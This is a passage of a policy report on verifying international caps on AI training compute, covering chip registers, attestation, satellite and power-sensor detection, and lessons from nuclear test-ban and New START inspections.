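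A register would give every AI chip an identity and record its movements from the factory to the scrapyard. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. A register does not prove where a chip is, but a trusted server can test its location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds remote video inspection, including tours in which the auditor directs the camera, and treats export control as a trial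 for methods that a later AI agreement might use.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, networking and power use for billing. But these records cover one company at a time, leave out firms that own their data centres, and belong to the party under inspection. Ansari found that the European Union's AI Act and the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent check.

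Attestation would remove the need to rely on the company's word about what a chip ran. The chip uses a key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement about the software it ran, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has the basic components, but according to Ansari its protected mode cannot yet cover work spread over several chips, and a frontier run uses thousands. No one has a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter that counts operations on the chip. Ansari quotes an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, the meters would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034, even if the leading manufacturers had begun in the spring of 2026.

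Engineers could fit external devices to existing chips sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would capture a cluster's network traffic so that both sides could check it later. The gateway's design is still schematic.

### A run of 10^26 FLOP

An example shows what these methods would have to detect. Suppose that a company trains a model with 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for inspections, uses the same figure. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the company gets 40 per cent of that speed. Each chip then delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, and the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29,000 chips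 for 100 days, or 200,000 chips for about two weeks.

A treaty that capped training compute without saying which operations it counted would also invite disputes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the A100, an older Nvidia chip, can do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The cheapest way to look for such a run is with satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s, or an equivalent number of other chips, draw about 10 megawatts (MW). A site that draws this much power needs cooling towers or large chillers, which stand out on a building of its size. In the study the paper relies on, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed every one below. A run split among smaller sites could therefore be missed.

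| Arrangement of the same run | Chips per site | Power per site | View from a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, two weeks | 200,000 | 200 MW | Unmistakable |
| One site, 100 days | 29,000 | 29 MW | Detectable |
| Three sites, 100 days | 9,600 | Just under 10 MW | At the limit |
| One site, one year | 7,900 | 8 MW | Below the limit |
| Thirty sites, 100 days | 960 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |

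A violator willing to spend a year on the run could even use a single site and stay below the 10 MW line. Electricity records would not settle the matter either, because a utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public images and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a hidden site with 100,000 chips could not be ruled out with full confidence, though it would be difficult to conceal.

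Splitting a training run across sites is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. Training a frontier model across thirty scattered sites may therefore be impossible today, but using three sites with good fibre links is a more realistic worry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites distributed training and better algorithms as reasons why inspectors cannot ignore small data centres.

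A complete register of chips would change this. In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip would save a copy of the model weights in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would receive only a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that can't be used to reconstruct the original. They would check the fingerprints from chips chosen at random from the register, and a single chip from a forbidden run would be enough to expose it.

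Suppose the cap is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the size of the run, and the country has a million registered chips. With 29,000 chips, the run crosses the cap after 50 days, and nearly all the chips save at least one incriminating fingerprint over the next 50 days. Inspectors who chose 80 chips at random afterwards would have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. Splitting the run across thirty buildings would hide it from satellites but would not change those odds.

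Spreading the run across owners is a more effective way to evade inspectors. If ten countries with a million chips each contributed a tenth of the run, inspectors who audited only one country would need to sample about 800 chips. Shavit proposes treating the world's chips as a single stock. He estimated that 232 inspectors could then catch any run of 10^25 FLOP, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million, which would roughly double the sampling, though a cap ten times higher would cut it by about nine-tenths.

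A fast run could also finish between inspections. Even if inspectors used all eighteen of the annual visits that New START allowed on a single site, evenly spaced, the visits would be 20 days apart, and the run on 200,000 chips takes only two weeks. Inspectors could still detect the run later from the fingerprints. With so many chips involved, a sample of 22 would be enough, although each chip would have had less time to save a fingerprint. But by then the model would exist and somebody may have copied it. Shavit suggests setting the alarm at a fraction of the cap and sampling continuously, so that inspectors catch a run before it finishes. An alarm at one-tenth of the cap would need about ten times as many inspections.

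These checks depend on chips that carry the logging software and appear in the register, and neither condition holds today. Shavit warned in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Of the 20.2 million chips in the later count, analysts could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unexplained, 3 per cent of which would be enough for the 100-day run.

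Detection also depends heavily on where governments set the cap. Draft agreements have set it at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A 100-day training run at the top of that range needs 290,000 chips and the output of a large power station, while one at the bottom needs 290 chips, which could fit in a few shipping containers. As algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the cap towards the bottom of that range to keep it safe.

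### Ford's objection

Christopher Ford looked at the same problem as a former government official. The table above lists his State Department posts, and in an earlier talk, *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (New Paradigms Forum), he said he had until recently been the most senior American official for arms control and nonproliferation. He spoke about verification and emerging technology at a conference in Reykjavik on 22 May 2025 and published the text as *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition* (Ford 2025).

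Ford expected verification to become harder on the whole, although better sensors, combined with AI that analyses their data, might help inspectors see through concealment as much as spy satellites did in the 1960s. In the Cold War, negotiators limited features such as a missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry, and both sides could see the silos. With software, the features that matter most to a negotiator "may lie only deep in the coding of a system's computer brain".

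An inspector would therefore have to look inside, and Ford doubted that any government would allow it. Revealing an unpublished software flaw that a state uses for hacking usually destroys its value. Revealing a model's weights would in a sense hand the AI "weapon" to the inspector, and even details of the training data could help an adversary corrupt it. Ford commented, "Good luck asking countries to sign up to those verification protocols!" Inspections of missile sites posed less of this problem, because seeing a missile did not give the inspector the weapon.

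Ford's other argument was that armed forces increasingly buy ordinary commercial products, so military use leaves fewer distinctive traces. He compared this to the failure, about 25 years earlier, of talks on a protocol to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention. The equipment for making biological weapons had already spread throughout civilian industry. He asked how anyone would verify a treaty on weaponised AI while the private sector was so busy developing the technology, and answered, "I really have no idea."

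This judgement about what governments will accept deserves weight because it comes from an experienced official, but it is not a technical finding. Ford told his audience that he was not a technologist, and he did not discuss compute caps. The treaty he had in mind would limit what an AI system can do as a weapon, whereas a cap limits what goes into making it, and much of that is outside the code. The biological comparison also fits a cap less well. A brewery and a weapons plant can use the same modest fermenter, but a run of 10^26 FLOP takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or a very long time. The comparison does hold for how those chips are used. The cluster that trains a forbidden model can serve a chatbot the next day, and Shavit concedes that inspectors have no straightforward way to tell AI training from climate modelling. Until they do, he would exempt some chips from logging,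 and a violator would want to use those.

Baker and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews, which require neither access to code nor new technology. They call the effectiveness of these sources unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Ford would probably be more sceptical. He recalled Obama-era enthusiasm for citizens using social media to police their own governments' compliance, and objected that this works best in liberal democracies and worst in the authoritarian states most likely to cheat.

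### Counting without looking inside

Technical proposers reply to Ford that inspectors can count compute without seeing the model. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors hold fingerprints, and the owner must account for each one with a record of the training run that produced it, including data, settings and intermediate weights. A computer that both sides trust then repeats parts of the training and checks that the result matches. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly proposes a secure processor, attached to the AI chip, that could certify that a run stayed within agreed limits without revealing how much compute the run used or how the model scored on its tests.

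For a cap, this would only partly answer Ford's point about weights. The inspector never receives them, but the weights and training data still have to go into the trusted computer. The owner would have to be certain that nothing leaked from a machine that a rival had helped to build. Nobody has built such a computer for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues include it among the infrastructure that verification still lacks. Both sides might also distrust the secure processor. American companies design most of the chips concerned, so a Chinese operator might reasonably fear a hidden back door, while American inspectors might suspect that a Chinese operator had tampered with the chip.

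A count of operations also doesn't measure what a model can do, which was Ford's main concern. With a better algorithm, a state could keep to the cap and still build the system the treaty was meant to prevent. Negotiators would have to settle for limiting a visible input instead of the dangerous capability. They have done something similar before. Ford pointed out that earlier treaties counted missiles and bombers and dealt with warheads only indirectly, because warheads are small and hard to find.

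External sensors avoid the need for a trusted computer, and recent experiments show how well they might work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A detector learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Detectors in two earlier studies, which had learned from examples of training, did much worse against some disguises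 that were not among those examples.

The sensor reads no weights or data, so it is close to what the reply to Ford requires. But Kimpson tested it on one chip running a small model, and nobody had tuned the disguises to defeat his detector. The detector also depends on an honest recording of the declared work, which inspectors must make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the recording used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would have seen nothing wrong.

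Measuring how much computing took place is harder than identifying what kind it was. A chip can use very different amounts of energy for the same number of operations, depending on the number format, the voltage and the values it multiplies. An operator can declare work that appears to need a lot of energy, run it with less and put the difference towards something else. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone therefore set only a loose upper limit on hidden compute. The limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and measure how much energy it needs. But they need the declared work to do that, which again raises the question of who may see it.

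### Daley's trade-off

Mark Daley bases a general argument on this difficulty. He is chief AI officer and a professor at Western University in Canada, and this report counts him as a scholar because his article mentions no experience of negotiating or inspecting. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) starts from an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, and would forbid undeclared or unmonitored runs above that amount. The law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access when something looked wrong.

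This agreement would let both countries build whatever they liked, as long as they gave warning. Daley thinks they might accept it if neither expected a small lead to last, because being surprised would then hurt them more than secrecy would help them. If either believed a large enough lead would be decisive, it would have no reason to join. Daley assumes that the two sides want an agreement and asks whether they could check one.

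Daley argues that any gain in assurance may expose more secrets, and that protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance. To confirm that a declared run was as large as its owner claimed, a monitor might want to know how many chips were involved, how they were connected, how busy they were and what traffic passed between them. The same facts would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lay and which sites did national-security work. An analyst who combined even a series of yes-or-no reports with satellite images, hiring and publications could work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The inspected state must also consider what a rival's future AI could infer from data the rival stores today.

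Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts what it shares, leaving the other side with less evidence that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which renews the fear of spying. For the first part of the loop, Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections can reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. For the last part, he cites the history of nuclear test-ban talks, including the 1963 dispute over the number of inspections. This evidence makes the loop plausible, but Daley has no AI agreement in which to observe it. Its strength would depend on how much a monitor needs to see.

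The power-sensor experiments show the trade-off Daley describes. Readings from outside a chip reveal little but leave a lot of doubt, which shrinks when inspectors can repeat the work. The experiments also suggest that reducing doubt need not bring a matching loss of secrets, because a neutral computer could repeat the work and release only the result. Daley allows for this. He asks for "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it picks up, and should let the inspected party check what it collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six narrow verification tasks, but says it remains conjecture whether anyone can do so against a hostile state.

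A compute cap would reveal less than Daley's agreement in one respect. The declarations in his agreement reveal that a large run is about to start, which is valuable intelligence for a rival. Under a cap, an honest party has no such run to announce, and inspectors need only confirm that no run exceeded the limit. But they would have to confirm this for every large cluster in the country, including those of the armed forces and intelligence agencies, where even the number of chips may be secret. The run in the example needs 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a government that exempted its military data centres could carry it out there without hiding any chips from the civilian register.

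## Who decides whether a party is cheating, and is the risk worth taking?

No method of checking a compute cap would catch every violation. Governments would have to decide what chance of missing one they could accept, and whether the evidence of a suspected violation was strong enough to act on. They have argued over both questions before, about nuclear weapons, and in the winter of 1962–63 the argument over acceptable risk narrowed to a choice between two small numbers.

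### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a permanent ban on nuclear tests. Other countries can detect an explosion in the air or the sea from a distance. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and in those years it was hard to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of a fixed number of suspicious tremors each year. The Eisenhower administration insisted on basing that number on scientific evidence about detection, while the Soviet Union proposed settling it by political decision.

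The United States then quickly lowered the number of inspections it demanded. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, written on 28 December 1962 and released three weeks later, President Kennedy (1963) said that Washington had once insisted on 12 to 20 a year and would now accept eight to ten. He had hoped Moscow would raise its own figure of two or three in return. Khrushchev believed Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had already told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that two to four might be enough. Dean denied it. Khrushchev replied on 7 January that inspection was unnecessary in general, and that he was offering two or three visits only for the sake of agreement.

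Khrushchev and Kennedy also disagreed about the visits. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy on the way to a site, and Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security measures during the journey. Khrushchev wanted inspections only in earthquake zones, but Kennedy answered that a tremor where earthquakes are rare would be highly suspicious. Moscow also offered to host unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", at three places. Kennedy wanted them in the most active zones, where they would be better at telling earthquakes from explosions. Khrushchev thought the Americans had already accepted the black boxes at a Pugwash conference, an unofficial meeting of scientists. Kennedy explained that the American scientists who signed the statement there spoke only for themselves and that none was a seismologist.

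According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, told his Soviet counterparts that a quota of inspection visits would be useless if other parts of the procedure could block them. Moscow ended those talks on 31 January and moved the subject to the disarmament committee in Geneva. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that by March Washington had come down to seven visits, Moscow would not go above three, and neither would move further.

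The treaty that negotiators initialled in Moscow on 25 July 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Realtime1960s' *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban* (1963) records that the treaty omitted underground tests because the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would not accept international inspection. Each side would use its own instruments to check that the other was complying.

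Neither three inspections a year nor seven would have made catching a secret test nearly certain. If instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests (both figures are invented), inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 28 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections and a 55 per cent chance with seven. They would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors.

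Whether those odds are good enough depends on what a government expects to gain and lose. Call the chance that the other side cheats *c*, and the chance that its cheating goes unnoticed until too late *m*. Call the benefit of an agreement that both sides keep *B*, and the loss from being cheated *L*. If a government that catches a cheat in time ends up no worse off than it would have been without a treaty, signing makes sense when

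(1 − *c*) × *B* is greater than *c* × *m* × *L*.

Suppose a government thinks cheating is as likely as not, and that being cheated would do twice as much harm as restraint would do good. It should sign if there are seven inspections, which make *m* 45 per cent, but not if there are three, which make *m* 72 per cent. A government that thought the harm and the benefit were equal should sign even with three. Seismologists can estimate *m*, but the other three quantities depend on judgements about an adversary and about what secret tests would be worth to it. The four quantities also affect one another, because a state that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat.

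Advances in seismology justified part of the American retreat on inspections. The Harvard Crimson thought they had made the demand for inspections look unwarranted. At the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, Romania's delegate argued that verification should now be based on each country's own stations. But seismology could not establish that seven inspections were enough and six were not.

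The failure to agree also meant that both countries legally kept testing underground until the early 1990s. In 1996 negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with a worldwide network of sensors and a right to inspect suspicious sites. The sensors work, but inspections can't take place because the treaty has never entered into force.

### What "effective" verification means

American officials later turned this kind of judgement into a standard. Defending SALT II in 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown called verification adequate if the United States could identify cheating large enough to threaten its security in time to respond. The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective". Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union over missiles in Europe, explained the term to the Senate in 1988 when he defended the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He said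 the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. James Baker, as secretary of state, added in 1992 that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations.

All three men accepted that some violations would go undetected. Their standard depends on what counts as militarily significant, which no instrument can measure, and on how long a response takes.

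In April 2026, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) likewise wrote in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, that sufficient confidence is "not a technical standard but a political one". Noah Mayhew, a researcher, led the project, and Adam Bernstein is a physicist from the American weapons laboratories. Their colleagues on the report include Nikolai Sokov, who took part in the INF and START negotiations for the Soviet and then the Russian foreign ministry; Laura Rockwood, the principal author of the IAEA's model Additional Protocol; and Michael Edinger, who spent 15 years at the State Department. The report draws on former negotiators and on a three-day workshop where 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers simulated a negotiation over warheads.

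Practitioners say each government decides for itself what probability of detection is acceptable and what size of violation is significant, and the two sides then negotiate common terms. Inspectors who can see more also learn more that has nothing to do with the treaty. Up-to-date data on where missiles are, for example, would help an enemy target them. Inspection rules therefore normally forbid anything they do not expressly allow. More visits also cost more money and disrupt more work. Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention generally happen no more than three times in ten years. Cost was also the main reason Washington and Moscow replaced START I with the simpler New START instead of extending it.

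Mayhew and colleagues also explain why a verification standard that suits one agreement can be inadequate for another. If a state hides a tenth of an arsenal of 4,000 warheads, the military balance hardly changes. Hiding a tenth of an arsenal of 100 matters far more, and once everyone else has disarmed, one or two hidden warheads could be decisive. Verification therefore has to become stricter as the permitted number falls.

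A compute cap could fall at either end of that scale. In the earlier example, a company crosses the cap on day 50 of a 100-day run. Suppose inspectors raise the alarm on day 60, and a rival immediately starts a matching run on an equal cluster. The rival would finish 60 days after the violator. If AI improves steadily and spreads through the economy, two months matter little, and this would count as effective verification. Someone who expects the next system to speed up the building of its successor would see those two months as equivalent to the last hidden warhead. Nitze's definition is compatible with both views.

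Negotiators sometimes avoid such disagreements with what diplomats call constructive ambiguity, wording that each side can read in its own way. Mayhew and colleagues call it risky, and useful mainly for secondary points. Negotiators drafting a cap would be tempted to leave the term "training run" ambiguous. A developer could train a model to just under the limit, stop, and start a second run from the resulting weights. Unless the text said whether that counted as one run or two, inspectors could measure everything correctly and the parties could still disagree about whether anyone had cheated.

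Some negotiators will accept less certainty about compliance in exchange for an agreement that is easier to reach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes verifying future nuclear limits by satellite, without on-site visits. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made a similar choice in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, relying on what they could detect without inspecting each other's territory. This approach would work poorly for AI because satellites cannot see what a data centre computes.

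### The person who writes the verdict

Under the bilateral treaties, each government judged whether the other was complying, and the two could argue about it in a joint commission. No court or agency ruled on compliance. On the American side, officials like Christopher Ford made this judgement. In his Reykjavik talk, Ford said that analysts usually work from fragmentary or ambiguous information, from sources of varying reliability, about things an adversary is trying to hide. They then compare their best inference with a treaty whose wording may also be unclear.

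Judging whether a party is cheating also depends partly on policy. Analysts have to decide how much certainty is enough, how serious the suspected violation would be, and whether a false accusation would do more harm than a missed breach. Ford still insisted that a finding must not become a policy choice, since some assessments are plainly better than others. He admitted that honest analysts can be badly wrong, as American analysts were about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

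If Kimpson's power sensor kept its rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 29,000 chips would produce more than 3,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the signals and raise the alarm threshold, and each increase would risk missing more real violations.

Ford said that he had seen pressure on analysts from both directions. He gave these examples from his own time in government.

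| Dispute | Who pressed, and why | What happened, according to Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Iran had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2003–05 | Career officials, who feared the finding would justify another war | His bureau published the finding in 2005 |
| North Korea's uranium programme, 2004 | Other State Department offices, because the finding would mean demanding intrusive checks | North Korea revealed a large centrifuge plant in 2010 |
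| Russia and the INF Treaty, first Trump administration | French and German officials, who wanted to save the treaty | All of NATO eventually agreed that Russia was in violation |
| Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal, 2018 | Colleagues who were certain that Iran was cheating | He refused to endorse a finding, because there was no evidence |
| Whether the COVID-19 virus was a Chinese weapon, 2020 | Colleagues who wanted to accuse China of breaking the biological weapons treaty | He refused again, for the same reason |

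This is one man's account, and he comes out of every dispute well. The officials he overruled might describe the disputes differently. But in the last two cases he resisted a finding that hawks in his own administration wanted, at some cost to himself, so it is hard to dismiss him as someone who always found violations.

Ford's remedy is the integrity and courage of the analyst. That would be a weak safeguard for an AI agreement, because many of the people able to interpret the evidence would work, or would recently have worked, for the companies being judged. A laboratory that wanted to resume training would benefit from a finding that a foreign rival had cheated, and a laboratory under suspicion would be the main source of technical explanations for its own behaviour.

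Ford's account of the INF dispute also complicates the advice from Vienna. Mayhew and colleagues blame the treaty's collapse in 2019 partly on the parties' failure to make full use of its commission. They advise governments to raise suspicions early and in private, because positions harden once an accusation is public. The United States did raise its complaint privately in 2013, a year before publishing it, but Russia kept the missile and later said its range was 480 kilometres, 20 short of the treaty's threshold. Privacy might have helped if both governments had wanted to settle the question, but it also suited some of America's allies, who according to Ford preferred to leave it unsettled.

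### The case for signing nothing

The bluntest opponents of AI arms control think no standard of verification would make it worth the risk. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, July 2026) argues that the United States should rely on its own power to keep advanced AI from its adversaries. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded and sold four companies, including semiconductor firms, and is a visiting scholar at Cambridge University's Centre for Geopolitics. Neither biography printed with the article mentions negotiating or verifying a treaty, so they write as analysts, though Hochberg knows the industry that chip controls depend on.

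Dodge and Hochberg's central argument is that an agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China. American courts enforce treaty commitments, and companies mostly obey them. In China the Communist Party stands above the law, so it could sign a limit and have its own laboratories ignore it. An American violation would also be harder to hide, since employees can go to the press and Congress can investigate. The United States would therefore slow down while China caught up. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing favours AI arms control because of this imbalance, and because China is behind in advanced models and the chips that run them.

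They add that AI cannot be inspected, because the same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein with no change that an inspector could see in an inventory. In their view, the competition is over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which is suitable for inspections or ceilings. They also say that sharing a dangerous technology under supervision can still spread it, as happened when some of the technology and trained staff that countries obtained under Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" ended up in weapons programmes.

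They also argue from history. Germany broke the Versailles Treaty, and other governments knew but lacked the will to enforce it. They call the Soviet and Russian compliance record extremely poor, and say that treaties stopped the United States from learning about the weapons covered while a country that cheated kept learning. They adopt the strategist Colin Gray's view that real limits are politically impossible between adversaries with different strategic cultures.

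They propose a unilateral alternative, in which Washington would coordinate industry with its allies and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the whole range of AI inputs, including chips, cloud access, software, intellectual property and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's hold on the most important inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think America should go as fast as it can in the meantime.

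The article discloses that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section on the current state of AI, and that the ideas and structure came from one author's conversations with it. A specialist writing program then produced the text, which Dodge and Hochberg edited. That section contains the argument that AI cannot be inspected and most of the case for export controls. The claims about unequal compliance and the history of broken treaties are in other sections. A model's help does not make an argument wrong, but the section is not testimony from anyone who has tried to carry out an inspection, so its arguments have to be judged on their evidence.

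Some of that evidence is good. The Soviet biological weapons programme and Russia's INF violation both went on for years. The inequality between open and closed societies is also real, and Ford made a similar point about relying on citizens to report cheating. But a treaty partner in Beijing would see a different inequality. The United States openly left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the Iran deal in 2018, and to the other party the result may look much the same as a breach.

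The claim about China's motives has less support. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, China's 2025 action plan called for cooperation, shared technology and a new organisation. They quote no Chinese proposal for a verified limit on training that Beijing could break. A wish to shape the rules would explain the plan just as well as an intention to cheat.

Their position on inspection is also in tension with their alternative. If nobody can keep track of chips in a country that has agreed to inspections, it should be even harder to keep them out of countries that have agreed to nothing. They admit that controls leak, citing an alleged smuggling scheme prosecuted in Singapore and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. They could answer that a leaky embargo still slows a rival, while a leaky treaty may slow only the honest side. That is a fair reply,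 and it makes the question one of degree, since an embargo is worth having if it keeps most chips out, and so is a treaty if its register includes most of them.

In terms of the earlier inequality, Dodge and Hochberg put *c* close to certainty. The left side then shrinks to almost nothing, and no affordable inspection can make the agreement worthwhile. Their case therefore depends much more on the prediction that China would cheat than on any claim about computers.

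### The case for treaties with people one distrusts

Michael Albertson, deputy director of a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, took part in the negotiation and ratification of New START and dealt with Russia's violation of the INF Treaty. He has worked for the Defense Department, the State Department and the staff of the National Security Council. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, Albertson (2026) blames Moscow and Beijing for much of the present breakdown in arms control. He expects neither to share American ideas of stability, but still wants a new binding treaty with Russia.

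He would build the treaty around information. The two sides would exchange data on their whole nuclear arsenals, notify each other of changes, and admit inspectors to warhead stores. The treaty could drop numerical limits, or set them safely above New START's, to leave Washington free to respond to China. It would last five years, with one possible five-year extension, and would let the United States withdraw over China's build-up and Russia withdraw over missile defence. If Russia and China refused to talk, he would have the United States stop pursuing them and strengthen its own position.

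This design keeps *L* small. A partner that broke a treaty with very high limits would gain little, so the United States could accept considerable doubt about compliance. Mayhew and colleagues defend treaties among rivals on similar grounds. They say states verify because they lack trust, and governments that refuse to negotiate until trust returns have the order backwards.

In *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?*, an interview recorded two weeks after New START expired, Albertson (2026) said such a treaty provides data and dialogue. Much of the data is classified, and the two governments generally cannot share it without a binding agreement. The treaty also obliged officials to keep meeting when relations were bad. He contrasted the United States' detailed knowledge of Russian strategic forces with its guesswork about Chinese ones, which no treaty covers.

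Albertson's answer to Dodge and Hochberg, however, is about whether agreements with a rival like Russia are worth having, and he leaves open whether an AI agreement would be. He writes that his approach includes no special provision for emerging technologies such as AI, and that 15 years of trying to bring in new threats and more countries have produced little.

### What New START's record shows

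Besides its cap on warheads, New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. By the American government's count, the two sides carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and the start of the pandemic in 2020. The treaty allowed each side eighteen a year, so the total equals the full allowance for nine years plus a few more inspections. Russia let American inspectors into its missile bases throughout that time, including after it seized Crimea.

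The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never restarted them. In August 2022 Russia formally withdrew its sites from inspection. Sleight's *Quit Playing Games with New START* reports that Russia blamed travel restrictions linked to sanctions, which it said kept its inspectors out of the United States and gave the Americans an unfair advantage. The two countries kept exchanging data and notifications even after the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Restoring Russian-U.S. Arms Control*. In January 2023 Washington declared that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections, but did not conclude that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limits. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and the United States responded by withholding its own data.

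New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. The Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* explains that they could not simply keep the inspections, because those largely depended on the binding agreement. On the treaty's last day, President Trump promised a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" in its place (Albertson 2026, *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*).

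This record doesn't fully support either camp. Russia accepted New START inspectors for nine years and apparently kept within the treaty's limits, although Dodge and Hochberg describe arms control with Moscow as relying on deceptive opponents. During the same period, Russia was violating the INF Treaty. The same government treated the two agreements differently, so its political system can't explain everything. New START inspections were running, while the INF Treaty's had ended in 2001, which suggests that inspection made a difference. But two cases can't prove this, and Russia may simply have had more to gain from the New START limits.

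The record counts against Albertson's view because it shows how easily a party can end verification. Russia refused inspections and then suspended the treaty, and the United States responded by withholding information too. Nothing in the treaty could make Russia reopen its bases to inspectors. Albertson himself regards the treaty as a hollow shell from February 2023 onwards, so for its last three years it supplied little of the data or dialogue that he values most.

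In the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future*, arms-control specialists judged that even then both sides could probably still count each other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence by their own means, though they would grow less sure about the warheads. An AI agreement would have a weaker fallback, because satellites could not replace inspectors if China shut them out of its data centres.

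### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of the dispute sounds like a clash of values and is really about facts that nobody has established yet.

| Question | Kind of question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors find and count most AI chips? | Factual | Trial inspections and a working register |
| Would China keep an AI agreement that it had signed? | Factual, but nobody can observe it beforehand | Its conduct under treaties that include inspections, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention |
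| How long will Western control of chipmaking last? | Factual | Chinese output and smuggling over the next few years |
| How much would a secret lead of two months be worth? | Factual, and the experts disagree | Evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research |
| How large a chance of a missed violation is tolerable? | Acceptable risk | A political decision |
| Is it worse to be cheated or to race without limits? | Acceptable risk, informed by the facts above | A political decision |

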